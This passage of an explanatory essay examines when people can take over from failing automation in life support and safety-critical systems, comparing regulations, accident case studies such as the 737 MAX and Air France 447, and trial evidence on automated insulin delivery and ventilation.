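The trial is good evidence that an open-source system can control blood sugar safely, but it does not show that openness helped, because the comparison group had no automation. Other studies suggest that open and commercial systems perform about equally well. *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a randomised trial in which 20 people used AndroidAPS for four weeks, with results similar to those of commercial systems. De Bock has some stake in this judgment because he led the larger trial. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of young people in British Columbia and found no clear advantage for either kind of system, though the families were not randomly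 assigned to them. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who started using Loop. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73%, but the study had no comparison group.

Publishing a program also doesn't make it good. *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* tested two open-source systems without meal announcements. The pigs' glucose was in range 58% of the time with AndroidAPS and 35% with Loop. Overnight, the figures were 90% and 22%. Anyone could have read both programs, but it took an experiment to find out how differently they would behave under these conditions.

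*Fully closed-loop systems* describes a small trial at a residential camp, where 16 adolescents used AndroidAPS with and without announcing their meals. Their glucose was in range about 80% of the time either way. The researchers had modified and locked the software, a sensible choice for an experiment, so the participants could not alter the algorithm. None of these studies tested whether people who can read and change their program cope better when it fails. Openness clearly gives them more authority and may improve their understanding, but it gives them no extra time to act, and their commands still pass through a phone and a pump that can break.

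### The case for making override difficult

Any control that lets a person correct the software also lets them interfere when the software is right. Suppose an insulin program makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. A careful user corrects 80 of the 100 mistakes but also overrides 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, or 198. Her overrides do more good than harm if the average needless one does less than about 40% as much harm as the average uncorrected mistake (80 ÷ 198). As programs improve, this condition becomes harder to meet, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions to override by mistake.

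Overcorrection is a familiar way to do such harm. Suppose a user's blood sugar is 14 mmol/l, her target is 6, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 2. She needs four units. Injected insulin works over several hours, so after one hour the reading may still be 13, and she impatiently takes another 3.5 units to close the remaining gap. Together, the 7.5 units would lower her blood sugar by 15 mmol/l, more than the 14 she started with. Unless she eats, she is heading for a severe low. A pump that blocks the extra dose because the first four units are still working protects her from this, though it may feel obstructive.

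People also switch off the warnings that an override depends on. In *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, counted 98 serious alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty of the events ended in death, and 36 involved alarms that had been wrongly turned off. Hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the count can't show how often they happen. Staff often silence alarms because so many are false, but they can silence a real alarm just as quickly.

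Unplugging is the crudest intervention. Some of the people Hjortdahl and colleagues interviewed took their pumps off during long or intense exercise to avoid low blood sugar, then had high blood sugar because they had received no insulin. This may still have been their best option. The intruder in the Nova Scotia barn killed 10,000 chickens by using an equally simple control.

A control path open to the owner may also be open to strangers. In June 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned that someone nearby could send wireless commands to certain older Medtronic pumps and change their insulin delivery. The FDA knew of no patients harmed this way, but Medtronic recalled the pumps because it could not fix the weakness with an update. Builders of open-source systems had been seeking out some of those models because the weakness let their own software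 control the dose. That same year, according to The Hospitalist, the FDA warned patients against using devices and algorithms it had not approved.

These objections apply more to careless overrides than to overrides in general. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) suggests limiting what the machine can deliver. A ventilator that mixes gases should never supply less than 21% oxygen, the level in ordinary air, and a drug pump should count the doses the body has not yet responded to. A designer could apply the same limits to ordinary manual commands and let the user exceed them only by a deliberate extra step. For example, a breakable seal makes a hand valve hard to open by accident, but a user who needs the valve can still open it in two seconds. Physical controls, such as a crank on a barn vent, also make it easier to keep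 strangers out because they have no wireless connection.

### What the rules require

Four sets of rules show how lawmakers and agencies have dealt with the five conditions. They cover farm animals, medical devices, spacecraft and AI, and they differ in legal force.

The European Union's Directive 98/58/EC, of 20 July 1998, protects farm animals, and member states had to apply it by the end of 1999. Its annex requires that equipment essential to the animals' health be "inspected at least once daily". Where animals depend on artificial ventilation, the annex requires "an appropriate backup system" to keep the air fresh and an alarm that warns of a breakdown. The alarm must be "tested regularly". The annex also requires enough staff with suitable ability, knowledge and competence.

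Daily inspection offers little protection against a sudden failure. If ventilation stops at a random moment, the next inspection is 12 hours away on average, with a 1 in 24 chance of coming within the first hour. Inspection is useful for finding worn belts and dead batteries before they cause a failure. Once ventilation fails, the backup keeps the animals alive, and if it starts automatically, nobody has to intervene. But the annex sets no limit on how long help may take to arrive, and it does not require the backup to be independent of the main controller's software. It also exempts fish, though a crowded tank may leave only 20 minutes to respond.

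The FDA guidance, issued on 29 September 2023, covers devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically, including insulin systems and some ventilators. It is not binding. "Should" marks a recommendation, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in another way. The guidance addresses human factors in unusual detail. It defines complacency and skill degradation, and asks manufacturers to treat both as possible causes of harm and to describe every fallback mode.

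In the FDA's example, a patient's sensor comes loose while a pump is controlling a drug, and the pump switches to a fixed, predetermined rate and notifies the clinician. The pump should also show why it switched, how much drug it has given and how the patient's vital signs have changed. A lack of this information slows many takeovers. The user's ability to "safely take over delivery of therapy should not be impeded", and the designer should allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls.

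Two of the FDA's other recommendations are just as useful. A device should warn the user when it has been delivering treatment at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target, which would expose the kind of hidden fault Bainbridge called camouflage. And if the instructions rely on the user to recognise a danger and step in, the manufacturer should supply test results showing that users can do so. The guidance is weaker on manual treatment. It describes fallback modes that run on the device itself, but does not recommend a separate means of treatment in case the whole device fails. It recommends training, partly in simulators, but sets no interval for refresher sessions.

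The 2008 version of NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems*, which the agency has since revised, requires that the crew of a spacecraft be able to "manually override higher level software control" and automation, provided that the change to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe. The spacecraft must also detect and announce faults in critical systems, and survive at least one accidental wrong action by an operator, such as a mistaken override. Because the requirement refers to "higher level" software, a crew member may overrule the program that decides to change modes while simpler software still carries the command to the valve. The document sets these requirements for the vehicle and leaves the crew's training to other documents.

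Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Gaube and colleagues write that oversight is meant to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect anomalies, avoid relying on it too much, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

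Article 14's provisions for stopping a system and reversing its outputs fit life support badly. The article requires a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state", but a ventilator in use has no safe state in which to halt. The right to reverse an output is also of little use once insulin is under the skin. A hospital could meet the wording with a button that stops the support and starts the grace time. A sensible reading would require the system to hand over to a backup before it halts, but the Act leaves that step to the manufacturer.

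Makers of life support also do not have to comply yet with the Act's duties for high-risk systems. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For uses that the Act lists directly, such as safety components of the electricity supply and systems that sort emergency calls, the deadline moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, a group that included medical devices when the EU adopted the Act, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A barn controller that follows fixed rules written by a person probably does not count as AI under the Act.

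| Condition | EU farm-animal directive | FDA guidance (not binding) | NASA human-rating requirements (2008) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Ventilation alarm; daily inspection | Alarms; notice of fallback and of treatment stuck at its maximum | Spacecraft must announce critical faults | Overseer must be able to detect anomalies |
| Understanding | Knowledgeable staff, in general terms | Reason for the change, recent doses and vital signs | Crew must be able to monitor systems | Overseer must be able to understand limits and interpret output |
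| Authority and separate manual path | Backup ventilation, not necessarily separate from the software | Takeover unimpeded; no path outside the device | Manual override, possibly through simpler software | Authority to override; no separate path |
| Skill | Competent staff; no drills | Training, with simulation suggested; no refresher interval | Left to other documents | Competent, trained overseers; no drills |
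| Time | Left out | Designer should consider reaction time | No general limit for a takeover | Left out |

All four deal with notice in some form. They are weakest on giving a person time to act and on manual control that still works when the software fails. Only the FDA asks designers to compare the user's reaction time with the time before harm, and it cannot compel them to. A manufacturer or farmer could therefore follow every rule in the table and still leave a supervisor unable to prevent harm.

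### Remedies, and the evidence for them

Regular practice is the obvious remedy for missing manual skills, and research on pilots gives it reasonable support. The FDA also recommends letting trainees experience complacency, failed alarms and rare emergencies in a simulator. It expects this to reduce errors but cites no trial in which it did. For patients, the closest evidence comes from the adults who went back to dosing their own insulin after eight weeks, but it does not cover a sudden pump failure. There seems to be no study comparing survival on farms or wards with and without drills.

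A drill can also test whether the other conditions hold. A farmer could trigger the alarm on an unannounced night and time how long it takes someone to reach the barn and open the vents. If it takes 35 minutes and the birds can survive only 30 without ventilation, more practice at opening vents will not help much. The farm needs someone closer, fewer birds or a backup that starts by itself. A fair drill has to include the locked doors and flat phone batteries of an ordinary night. It should not cut off the birds' air unless someone is standing at the switch to restore it.

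Manual and analogue backups can work when the control program has failed. A mechanical thermostat wired directly to one large fan, and set a few degrees above the controller's target, would start the fan even if the computer had crashed. It can't respond to humidity or the birds' age, but it has no software to fail. The oxygen stores tested in Uganda show that a simple reserve can bridge most power cuts, which is evidence that backups can work without human action. Hand-operated equipment has a weaker record, because it works only if a trained person is beside it. Both kinds deteriorate without maintenance, as the fish farmers with idle backups found, so a backup needs its own scheduled test.

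Under source-code escrow, a company deposits its program with a third party, which releases it to customers if the company closes. This could have helped users of the Argus II eye implant, whose manufacturer laid off most of its staff, but only if someone had been able to understand the released code. If Naur was right, the deposit preserves the program text but not the programmers' theory of it. An open-source insulin system is better protected in this respect, because people who use the code every day also discuss and change it. Escrow takes weeks or months, which is too slow for an emergency. There seems to be no published evidence that it has kept a life-support device in service.

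A right to repair gives owners the manuals, parts and software tools that manufacturers often reserve for their own technicians. Colorado passed such a law for farm equipment in 2023. For life support, the main benefit would be prevention, since a farmer who can read a fault code and replace a sensor may avoid a later emergency. Manufacturers object that poor repairs could injure patients and that repair tools could help intruders. In a 2018 report to Congress, the FDA found too little evidence to conclude that medical device servicing, including by independent repairers, posed a widespread safety problem. This weakens the manufacturers' objection but doesn't show that wider access to repair saves lives.

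## Failures that operators could not reverse, and some they could

To take over from the software, operators must notice the problem, understand it, have a manual way to intervene and the authority to use it, and have enough skill and time. These five conditions are hard to check in advance. After a failure, investigators can often work out which one was missing by using equipment logs and witness accounts to establish what each person knew and when.

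### Two storage tanks on one weekend

Fertility clinics keep frozen eggs and embryos in tanks of liquid nitrogen. The nitrogen slowly boils away, so an automatic filler tops it up, a controller tracks the level and temperature, and an alarm alerts someone if the tank warms. On the weekend of 3 and 4 March 2018, one tank failed at University Hospitals near Cleveland, Ohio, and another at Pacific Fertility Center in San Francisco. The tanks came from different makers, and nobody has shown a link between the failures.

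In Cleveland, the filler had been broken for weeks before the tank failed. A level sensor stopped working in January, and staff then poured in nitrogen by hand on the manufacturer's advice, according to federal inspection findings published by News 5 Cleveland. This override kept the embryos frozen into March, but the hospital later suspected that filling by hand had contributed to the failure, according to the Associated Press (2018). WKYC reports that staff were days away from moving everything into a spare tank.

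On the Saturday, an employee checked the temperature before leaving at about 1.20 p.m. and found it normal. It began to rise at 2 p.m. When the next person came in, at about 7.20 on Sunday morning, the alarm was sounding and the display read −32 °C, well above the alarm limit of −160 °C. The employee responsible for responding to alarms told inspectors that people would have a couple of hours to act once one sounded, but by Sunday morning the tank had been warming for more than 17 hours.

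A monitoring company was supposed to relay the alarm by phone or email. Accounts differ on why it did not. Good Morning America (2018) quotes a letter in which the hospital's chief executive wrote that the remote alarm was off and that nobody knew how long it had been off. Staff told the inspectors that the company had received the alarm but not passed it on. Either way, the alarm would have gone to only one person, who worked at the site nine days a month and spent the rest in other states. The tank's manual recommended at least three contacts and a separate temperature alarm. The relay had also failed in January, when the filler broke, and nobody had asked the company why.

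The level reading would not have warned anyone either. At 2 p.m. on Saturday it was 13 inches, which was within the permitted range of 10 to 23 but may have been wrong. The manual told users to lift the lid every day and look for vapour, which needs no sensor, but staff had not been recording these checks. The inspectors counted 2,751 lost eggs and embryos, and the hospital later put the number above 4,000. Staff had a spare tank and weeks of practice at filling by hand, but no warning that they needed to act.

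The San Francisco failure is known mainly from lawsuits. According to the complaint in *O.J. v. Chart Inc* (2020), an embryologist walking through the laboratory found a tank's lid stuck and water on the floor. About 3,500 eggs and embryos had thawed. The clinic blamed a manufacturing defect and a faulty controller that the tank's maker, Chart, had not recalled. BioNews reports that Chart accused the clinic of misusing the tank and failing to respond to alarms.

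In June 2021 a jury found Chart 90% responsible and awarded five patients nearly $15 million. Courthouse News reports that jurors considered a manufacturing defect the primary cause, and found that Chart had negligently failed to recall the controller, which monitored the nitrogen and sent the alerts. Jurors also found that Chart knew of a defect that prevented accurate temperature readings, according to The Nation's *Jury awards $15 million in landmark case over embryos, eggs destroyed* (2021). If they were right, the same faulty device took the readings and raised the alarm, a weakness that designers avoid by making alarms independent. Chart and the clinic appealed, but the patients settled days before the hearing, according to Fertility Bridge's *Chart Inc reserves >$300 million to settle suits*, so no appeals court reviewed the verdict.

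### The 737 MAX and its trim wheel

An aircraft in flight has no safe state either, so its pilots have to keep it flying while they deal with a fault. Lion Air flight 610 crashed about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on both a program called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

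MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that tilts to raise or lower the nose. Pilots trim the aircraft by setting the stabiliser's angle with thumb switches that run an electric motor, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose was unusually high. If a single sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS tilted the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds to lower the nose. When the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds and started again if the reading was still high.

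A closed loop normally stops acting when the measured condition improves. On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees, so its reading stayed high however far the nose dropped. Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its 2019 final report that the captain had trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed less, and the aircraft dived. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS, and the crew did not know why the nose kept dropping. They were also dealing with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

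Another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor, then flew on to Jakarta trimming by hand. But they did not record in the maintenance log that they had used the switches or that the control column had shaken, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned how they had coped.

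After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines to have pilots use those switches, and the Ethiopian crew did. The preliminary report by Ethiopian investigators (2019) gives the stabiliser's position in trim units, where a lower number points the nose further down. MCAS moved it from 4.6 to 2.1, the pilots brought it back to 2.4, and MCAS then moved it to 0.4. The pilots had raised it only to 2.3 when they cut the power. That stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the motor they needed to finish the correction. On earlier 737s, one of the two switches cut off only the automatic commands and left the pilots' thumb switches working, but on the MAX either switch cut off both.

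The pilots still had the trim wheel, which moves the stabiliser through cables, but it was little help because the air was pressing hard on the stabiliser. To hold the nose up, they had to pull back on the column. This moved the elevators, the hinged flaps along the stabiliser's rear edge, and added to the load on the wheel. The load also grows with the square of airspeed, so at 340 knots, the aircraft's normal limit, it is about 1.85 times what it is at 250 knots. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft went past the limit. The first officer tried the wheel and reported that it did not work.

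Older 737 manuals described a way round this. The pilots pull less hard and let the nose fall, which reduces the load on the stabiliser. They then turn the trim wheel quickly, pull up and repeat. This requires height, and flight 302 was only a few thousand feet above the ground. In the last half minute the pilots apparently restored power to the electric trim and briefly trimmed nose-up. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft dived.

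The plane crashed less than four minutes after the first MCAS movement. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew could have done. The US National Transportation Safety Board accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but argued that the crew could have recovered by using existing procedures properly. Reducing engine power early would have made the manual trim wheel easier to turn. Even on that view, the crew had to control their speed correctly in the first minutes of a confusing emergency to still be able to turn the wheel.

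### A flyable aircraft over the Atlantic

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had working controls. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was cruising from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became wrong and the autopilot disconnected at 2.10 a.m., according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

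The readings became valid again within about a minute. The crew could have kept the aircraft level by holding the nose and engine power roughly where they were, which is the basis of the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Instead, the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Recovery from a stall requires lowering the nose. The BEA found that the two copilots never connected the lost readings with the procedure and never diagnosed the stall. When the captain returned after a minute and a half, the aircraft was already in the stall that lasted until impact.

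Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The investigators, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2012), wrote that the training records gave no convincing evidence that the necessary skills had been "correctly developed and maintained". The pilots may have lost those skills or never learned them, so the crash is weaker evidence of skill decay than people often assume.

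The cockpit instruments may also have misled the pilots. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) raises the possibility that the pilot was following the flight director's steering commands, which investigators had to reconstruct because the flight recorder did not store them. The stall warning was also confusing. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the sensor data needed for the warning, and it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

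The chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, thought only a very experienced crew with a clear understanding of the situation would have stabilised the aircraft, DW reports. False airspeeds also misled nearly all the pilots Casner and colleagues tested, so the crew's early mistakes were probably not unusual. The crew could fly the aircraft manually but did not understand what was happening, and they had about a minute to work it out before the stall.

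### Emergency calls that failed in silence

For almost 14 hours on 18 September 2025, about three-quarters of emergency calls made through part of the Optus mobile network in Australia failed to connect. Information Age reports that the outage was at first linked to four deaths, but its *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) gives the number as two. Linking a death to the outage does not establish that a working call would have prevented it.

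The failure began with a planned upgrade of a firewall, a device that filters traffic between networks. Shortly after midnight, engineers at Optus's contractor, Nokia, locked a gateway in South Australia to block new calls, but they did not divert emergency calls first. Ordinary calls soon moved to other gateways automatically, but emergency calls did not, because each one needed a new registration and the phone had to select whether to try another gateway, another company's network or another radio technology.

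A phone that cannot reach its own network is supposed to place an emergency call through any other. Kerry Schott's independent review for the Optus board found that this mostly failed. Of 605 people who tried to call, 150 got through, 66 on other companies' networks and 84 by another route within Optus, according to an account of the review published by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* gives the number who got through as 105, but 150 is consistent with Optus's count of 455 failed callers.

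Optus had earlier cut the time a phone spends on one attempt from 600 seconds to 10, so that certain Google phones could retry sooner after a failed call. Other Australian networks allowed 150 to 600 seconds. Schott thought the shorter limit had probably made phones less likely to switch networks successfully. Calls that did connect could take 40 to 60 seconds, while the caller heard nothing.

Nokia's engineers received an alert within minutes and took it for a side effect of the planned work. After a second alert, Optus staff asked Nokia whether the upgrade was the cause, but nobody investigated further. Later checks showed call failures rising, which the engineers also missed. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure confined to a few regions. Telstra, which answers emergency calls and passes them to the right service, did not notice the outage either.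 iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that 66 extra calls from other networks over 14 hours, fewer than five an hour across two states and a territory, did not stand out.

From 10.13 a.m., at least five customers told Optus's call centre that they could not reach the emergency number, but staff did not escalate any of the reports. They followed a script, asking about immediate danger and then looking for a fault in the caller's phone or the local network. South Australia's ambulance service alerted Optus at 1.15 p.m., according to the timeline that Optus gave the Senate and Information Age published, or at 1.31, according to Schott's review. Optus then tested the emergency number and declared a major incident at 1.51. Nokia unlocked the gateway at 2.31, undoing the change within minutes of being told to.

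Even then, the scale of the failure was hard to see. Nokia searched its records and found no failed emergency calls, because the calls had never reached the part of the network that created the records. Optus's managers first believed 10 calls had failed, then 100, and by midnight more than 600.

Schott counted at least ten mistakes, which she attributed to "a lack of care about a critical service" and poor adherence to procedure. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on the software engineer's blog Surfing Complexity, disputes that explanation. The engineers followed the chosen procedure as written, and three reviewers had approved it, but it was the wrong procedure for the job because it left out the diversion. One engineer had asked for the gateway to be isolated as a precaution, though the previous six upgrades of that type had gone well without that step. Alerts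 during planned work are also often ambiguous.

The blogger's objection is good, although he had only Schott's account and did not know how the engineers normally worked. Fifteen of the 18 planned firewall upgrades had already succeeded, so an engineer had some reason to expect another harmless alert. Automation complacency develops this way, and telling people to care more would do little to prevent it. Monitoring by region, or a test emergency call after every change, would have exposed the fault without depending on anyone's judgment at one in the morning.

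The callers were worse off than the engineers. They could have borrowed a phone on another network, but they could not tell that their own was at fault. Australia's communications regulator took Optus to court in July 2026, alleging breaches on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026). On 11 September another Optus fault, lasting 76 minutes, disrupted some emergency calls, according to The Straits Times' *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Optus outage*.

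### Working the substations by hand

On 23 December 2015, intruders got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and remotely opened circuit breakers, the large switches that connect a substation to the lines it supplies. Some operators watched this happen on their screens and could not stop it. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to ICS-CERT, a US government team for industrial control system security, whose investigators visited Ukraine and interviewed the companies' staff.

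The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. This restored power within about six hours, although the control systems remained impaired for months. The crews needed to know which breakers to close and how to close them safely, but not how the intruders had got in. The equipment still had hand controls that worked without the computers.

The crews were probably skilled partly because the grid was only modestly automated, since people who still switch equipment by hand in their ordinary work need no special drill. Kim Zetter, who investigated the attack for *Wired* in 2016, warned that many American control systems had no manual backup of this kind. A company that removes hand controls to save on maintenance may never notice the loss during normal operation.

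Manual restoration was fast enough for most customers, because a house in December takes several hours to cool and a refrigerator stays cold for about as long. But a patient at home on a ventilator with a four-hour battery would have needed another source of power well before the last crew finished.

### A spinning spacecraft

In spaceflight, it is seldom possible to send someone to help. On 16 March 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott had just docked their Gemini 8 spacecraft with an uncrewed vehicle called Agena when the joined craft began to roll while out of radio contact with the ground. NASA's official history of the Gemini programme, *On the Shoulders of Titans* (Hacker and Grimwood, 1977), describes what they did next.

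Armstrong steadied the craft with Gemini's thrusters, the small rockets that turn it, but the roll came back. The astronauts suspected Agena, whose control system had worried the ground staff, and eventually separated from it. But one of Gemini's own thrusters had stuck on, probably because of an electrical fault, and without the heavy Agena attached, it spun Gemini faster, to about one turn a second. The astronauts' vision blurred, and they were at risk of blacking out.

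Gemini had a second set of thrusters for reentry, with its own fuel. Armstrong switched off the main set and used the second to stop the spin by hand. He then found the faulty thruster by testing the main ones one at a time. The astronauts had misdiagnosed the problem for most of the emergency, and they survived because switching to the second set would have worked whichever main thruster had failed.

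The rescue used about three-quarters of the fuel in the second set. Mission rules then required the crew to come home early, and they landed in the Pacific that day. The fault was electrical, so it is little evidence of how often software fails, but it is good evidence for backups that share no parts with the system they replace. Armstrong was an experienced test pilot in an exceptionally well-trained crew, so a backup he could use while spinning might not save an ordinary operator.

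### The cases compared

In the table, "present" means people had enough of the condition to act, whether or not they used it. The entries are judgments made in hindsight.

| Case | Notice | Understanding | Authority and manual path | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland tank | Missing | Present | Present | Present | A couple of hours after the alarm |
| San Francisco tank | Missing, for disputed reasons | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
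| Lion Air 610 | Present | Missing | Present, but the crew did not know to use it | Not tested | Less than 12 minutes |
| Same aircraft, evening before | Present | Present | Present | Present | Enough |
| Ethiopian 302 | Present | Partly present | Missing once the wheel became too heavy | Disputed | Less than 4 minutes |
| Air France 447 | Lost airspeed noticed, stall not | Missing | Present | Doubtful | About a minute before the stall |
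| Optus engineers | Missing for 13 hours | Present once alerted | Present | Present | Too late for many callers |
| Ukrainian substations | Present | Present | Present | Present | Hours |
| Gemini 8 | Present | Wrong at first | Present | Present | Minutes |

All three recoveries had a working manual path, but so did at least four of the failures. In those four, people either did not know anything was wrong or did not understand what they were seeing. Crank handles and spare tanks would not have helped them without better alarms and clearer displays. Ethiopian 302 is the only case in which people clearly tried the manual path and found it did not work.

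These proportions can't be read as rates, because investigated disasters are a selected sample. Suppose people take over from failing automation 1,000 times and succeed in 990. Investigators will study the ten disasters closely and may never hear about most of the rest. The ten can show how a takeover fails, but not how often. The Lion Air crew's successful flight would probably have remained an incomplete entry in a maintenance log if the aircraft had not crashed the next morning.

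The BEA partly corrected for this by studying other cases in which Airbus A330s and A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. Those aircraft landed safely, so losing the readings was not enough on its own to cause a crash. Comparisons like this are rare outside aviation. Farm losses seldom get a public investigation, and owners and insurers usually keep what they learn about a failed controller to themselves.

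## Lives saved by automation and the danger of faults shared by many devices

Accident investigators study patients harmed when a machine failed, but seldom those who would have been harmed without it. Advocates of automation argue that a fair judgment must count both groups. Without an insulin pump's program, a parent often has to get up in the night, half asleep, to work out a child's dose. People tire, forget and miscalculate, so a program that sometimes fails can still be safer than the person it replaced.

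### Insulin dosed by hand and by machine

Working out an insulin dose is hard even for someone who is awake. The right dose depends on several personal settings and on when the user takes it, and the body's need for insulin changes from day to day. One risk is overcorrecting high blood glucose and driving it too low. Ware, Wilinska and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm*, checked whether an automated system's "Boost" button, which raises delivery by about 35%, carries the same risk. The 76 users spent 3.2% of the time below 3.9 mmol/l on days when they pressed it and 3.3% on other days, so the extra insulin did not seem to cause more low blood glucose.

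Better evidence comes from the randomised trials reviewed in *Closed-loop systems* (Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton, 2024). In pooled results, automation adds about 10 percentage points to the share of time that blood sugar spends in the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/l, or nearly two and a half hours a day, and cuts the time below that range by 9 to 16 minutes a day. The table gives eight of the trials. A severe low is an episode of low blood sugar in which the user needs another person's help.

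| Participants | Length | Gain in time in range (percentage points) | Severe lows (automated / comparison) | Ketoacidosis (automated / comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 326 people aged 6 and over | 13 weeks | 11.0 | 10 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| 252 people aged 2 to 80 | 6 months | 12.0 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| 168 people aged 14 and over | 26 weeks | 11.0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 133 people aged 6 to 18 | 6 months | 6.7 | 4 / 3 | 2 / 0 |
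| 120 adults aged 25 to 70 | 6 months | 14.8 | 8 / 7 | 1 / 2 |
| 82 adults with poorly controlled diabetes | 6 months | 27.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 124 pregnant women (CamAPS FX) | Until delivery | 10.5 | 6 / 5 | 1 / 1 |
| 95 pregnant women (MiniMed 780G) | Until delivery | 1.9, not significant | 8 / 7 | 1 / 1 |

The 82 adults with poorly controlled diabetes, whose blood sugar was in range only 36% of the time at the start, gained the most. This supports the advocates' point that the machine is most helpful to people who were struggling.

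The MiniMed trial in pregnancy found almost no gain from automation. This may be because pregnant women need to keep their glucose in a tighter range, between 3.5 and 7.8 mmol/l, and the pump's lowest target is 5.6. CamAPS FX can be set to 4.4. A smaller trial of an older MiniMed model, with 47 pregnant women, found that they spent 62% of the time in range with automation and 68% without, though the difference could be due to chance. Kadiyala and colleagues belong to the Cambridge group that developed CamAPS FX, so they have a stake in this comparison.

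The trials are much weaker evidence about emergencies, because so few happened. Excluding trials in pregnancy and one trial that compared two automated systems, the cases reported in the review total 33 severe lows and 7 of ketoacidosis in the automated groups, against 25 and 4 in the comparison groups. Some trials put about twice as many people in the automated group, so these totals do not suggest that automation is more dangerous, and the pooled analyses found no increase in either emergency. However, the trials also don't show that automation prevents emergencies.

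Trial participants also tend to be motivated and treated by specialists, but records of more than 170,000 ordinary users show about the same 10-point gain. Those records compare people with their own past, so other changes in care may account for some of the gain. None of these studies shows that automation saves lives. High blood sugar damages the eyes, kidneys and heart over many years, so better control should eventually prevent some deaths, but six months is too short to observe that.

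### Ventilators that adjust themselves

Patients die in intensive care often enough for researchers to count deaths in a trial. Much of the research concerns weaning, in which staff gradually reduce a ventilator's support until the patient can breathe alone. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, gives three reasons for automating weaning: it takes a lot of staff time and attention, staff follow protocols inconsistently, and a program can adjust the support from minute to minute.

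Cochrane's *Can automated systems reduce the time people spend on breathing machines*, a 2025 review of 62 trials with 5,052 patients, found that automated systems probably shorten adults' time on the ventilator by 1.7 days and probably reduce the need to put the breathing tube back in. It also found that they probably make little or no difference to the number of deaths.

A much larger trial, ACTiVE, followed at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 1,201 adults to either a self-adjusting ventilator or one that staff adjusted under a strict protocol. Over 28 days, the median patient spent 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator with automation and 16.3 days without it, a difference that was not significant.

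Death rates were similar in the two groups, at 37.2% with automation and 36.5% without, according to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a critical appraisal of the trial. The uncertainty range runs from a 14% lower risk of death to a 25% higher one, so even this trial can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. The automated ventilators controlled breathing better. Among the 13% of patients with enough data, 26.9% of those on automated ventilation were in a range the researchers considered critical, compared with 45.0% of the others.

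The earlier trials and ACTiVE differ partly in what they compared the machine with. NEJM Clinician notes that most of the earlier trials were small or took place in units with variable practices. ACTiVE compared the machine with expert staff who had agreed to follow a protocol, so matching them is an achievement. The Bottom Line suggests that automation might do better than staff where trained people are scarce. This is plausible, but ACTiVE did not test it.

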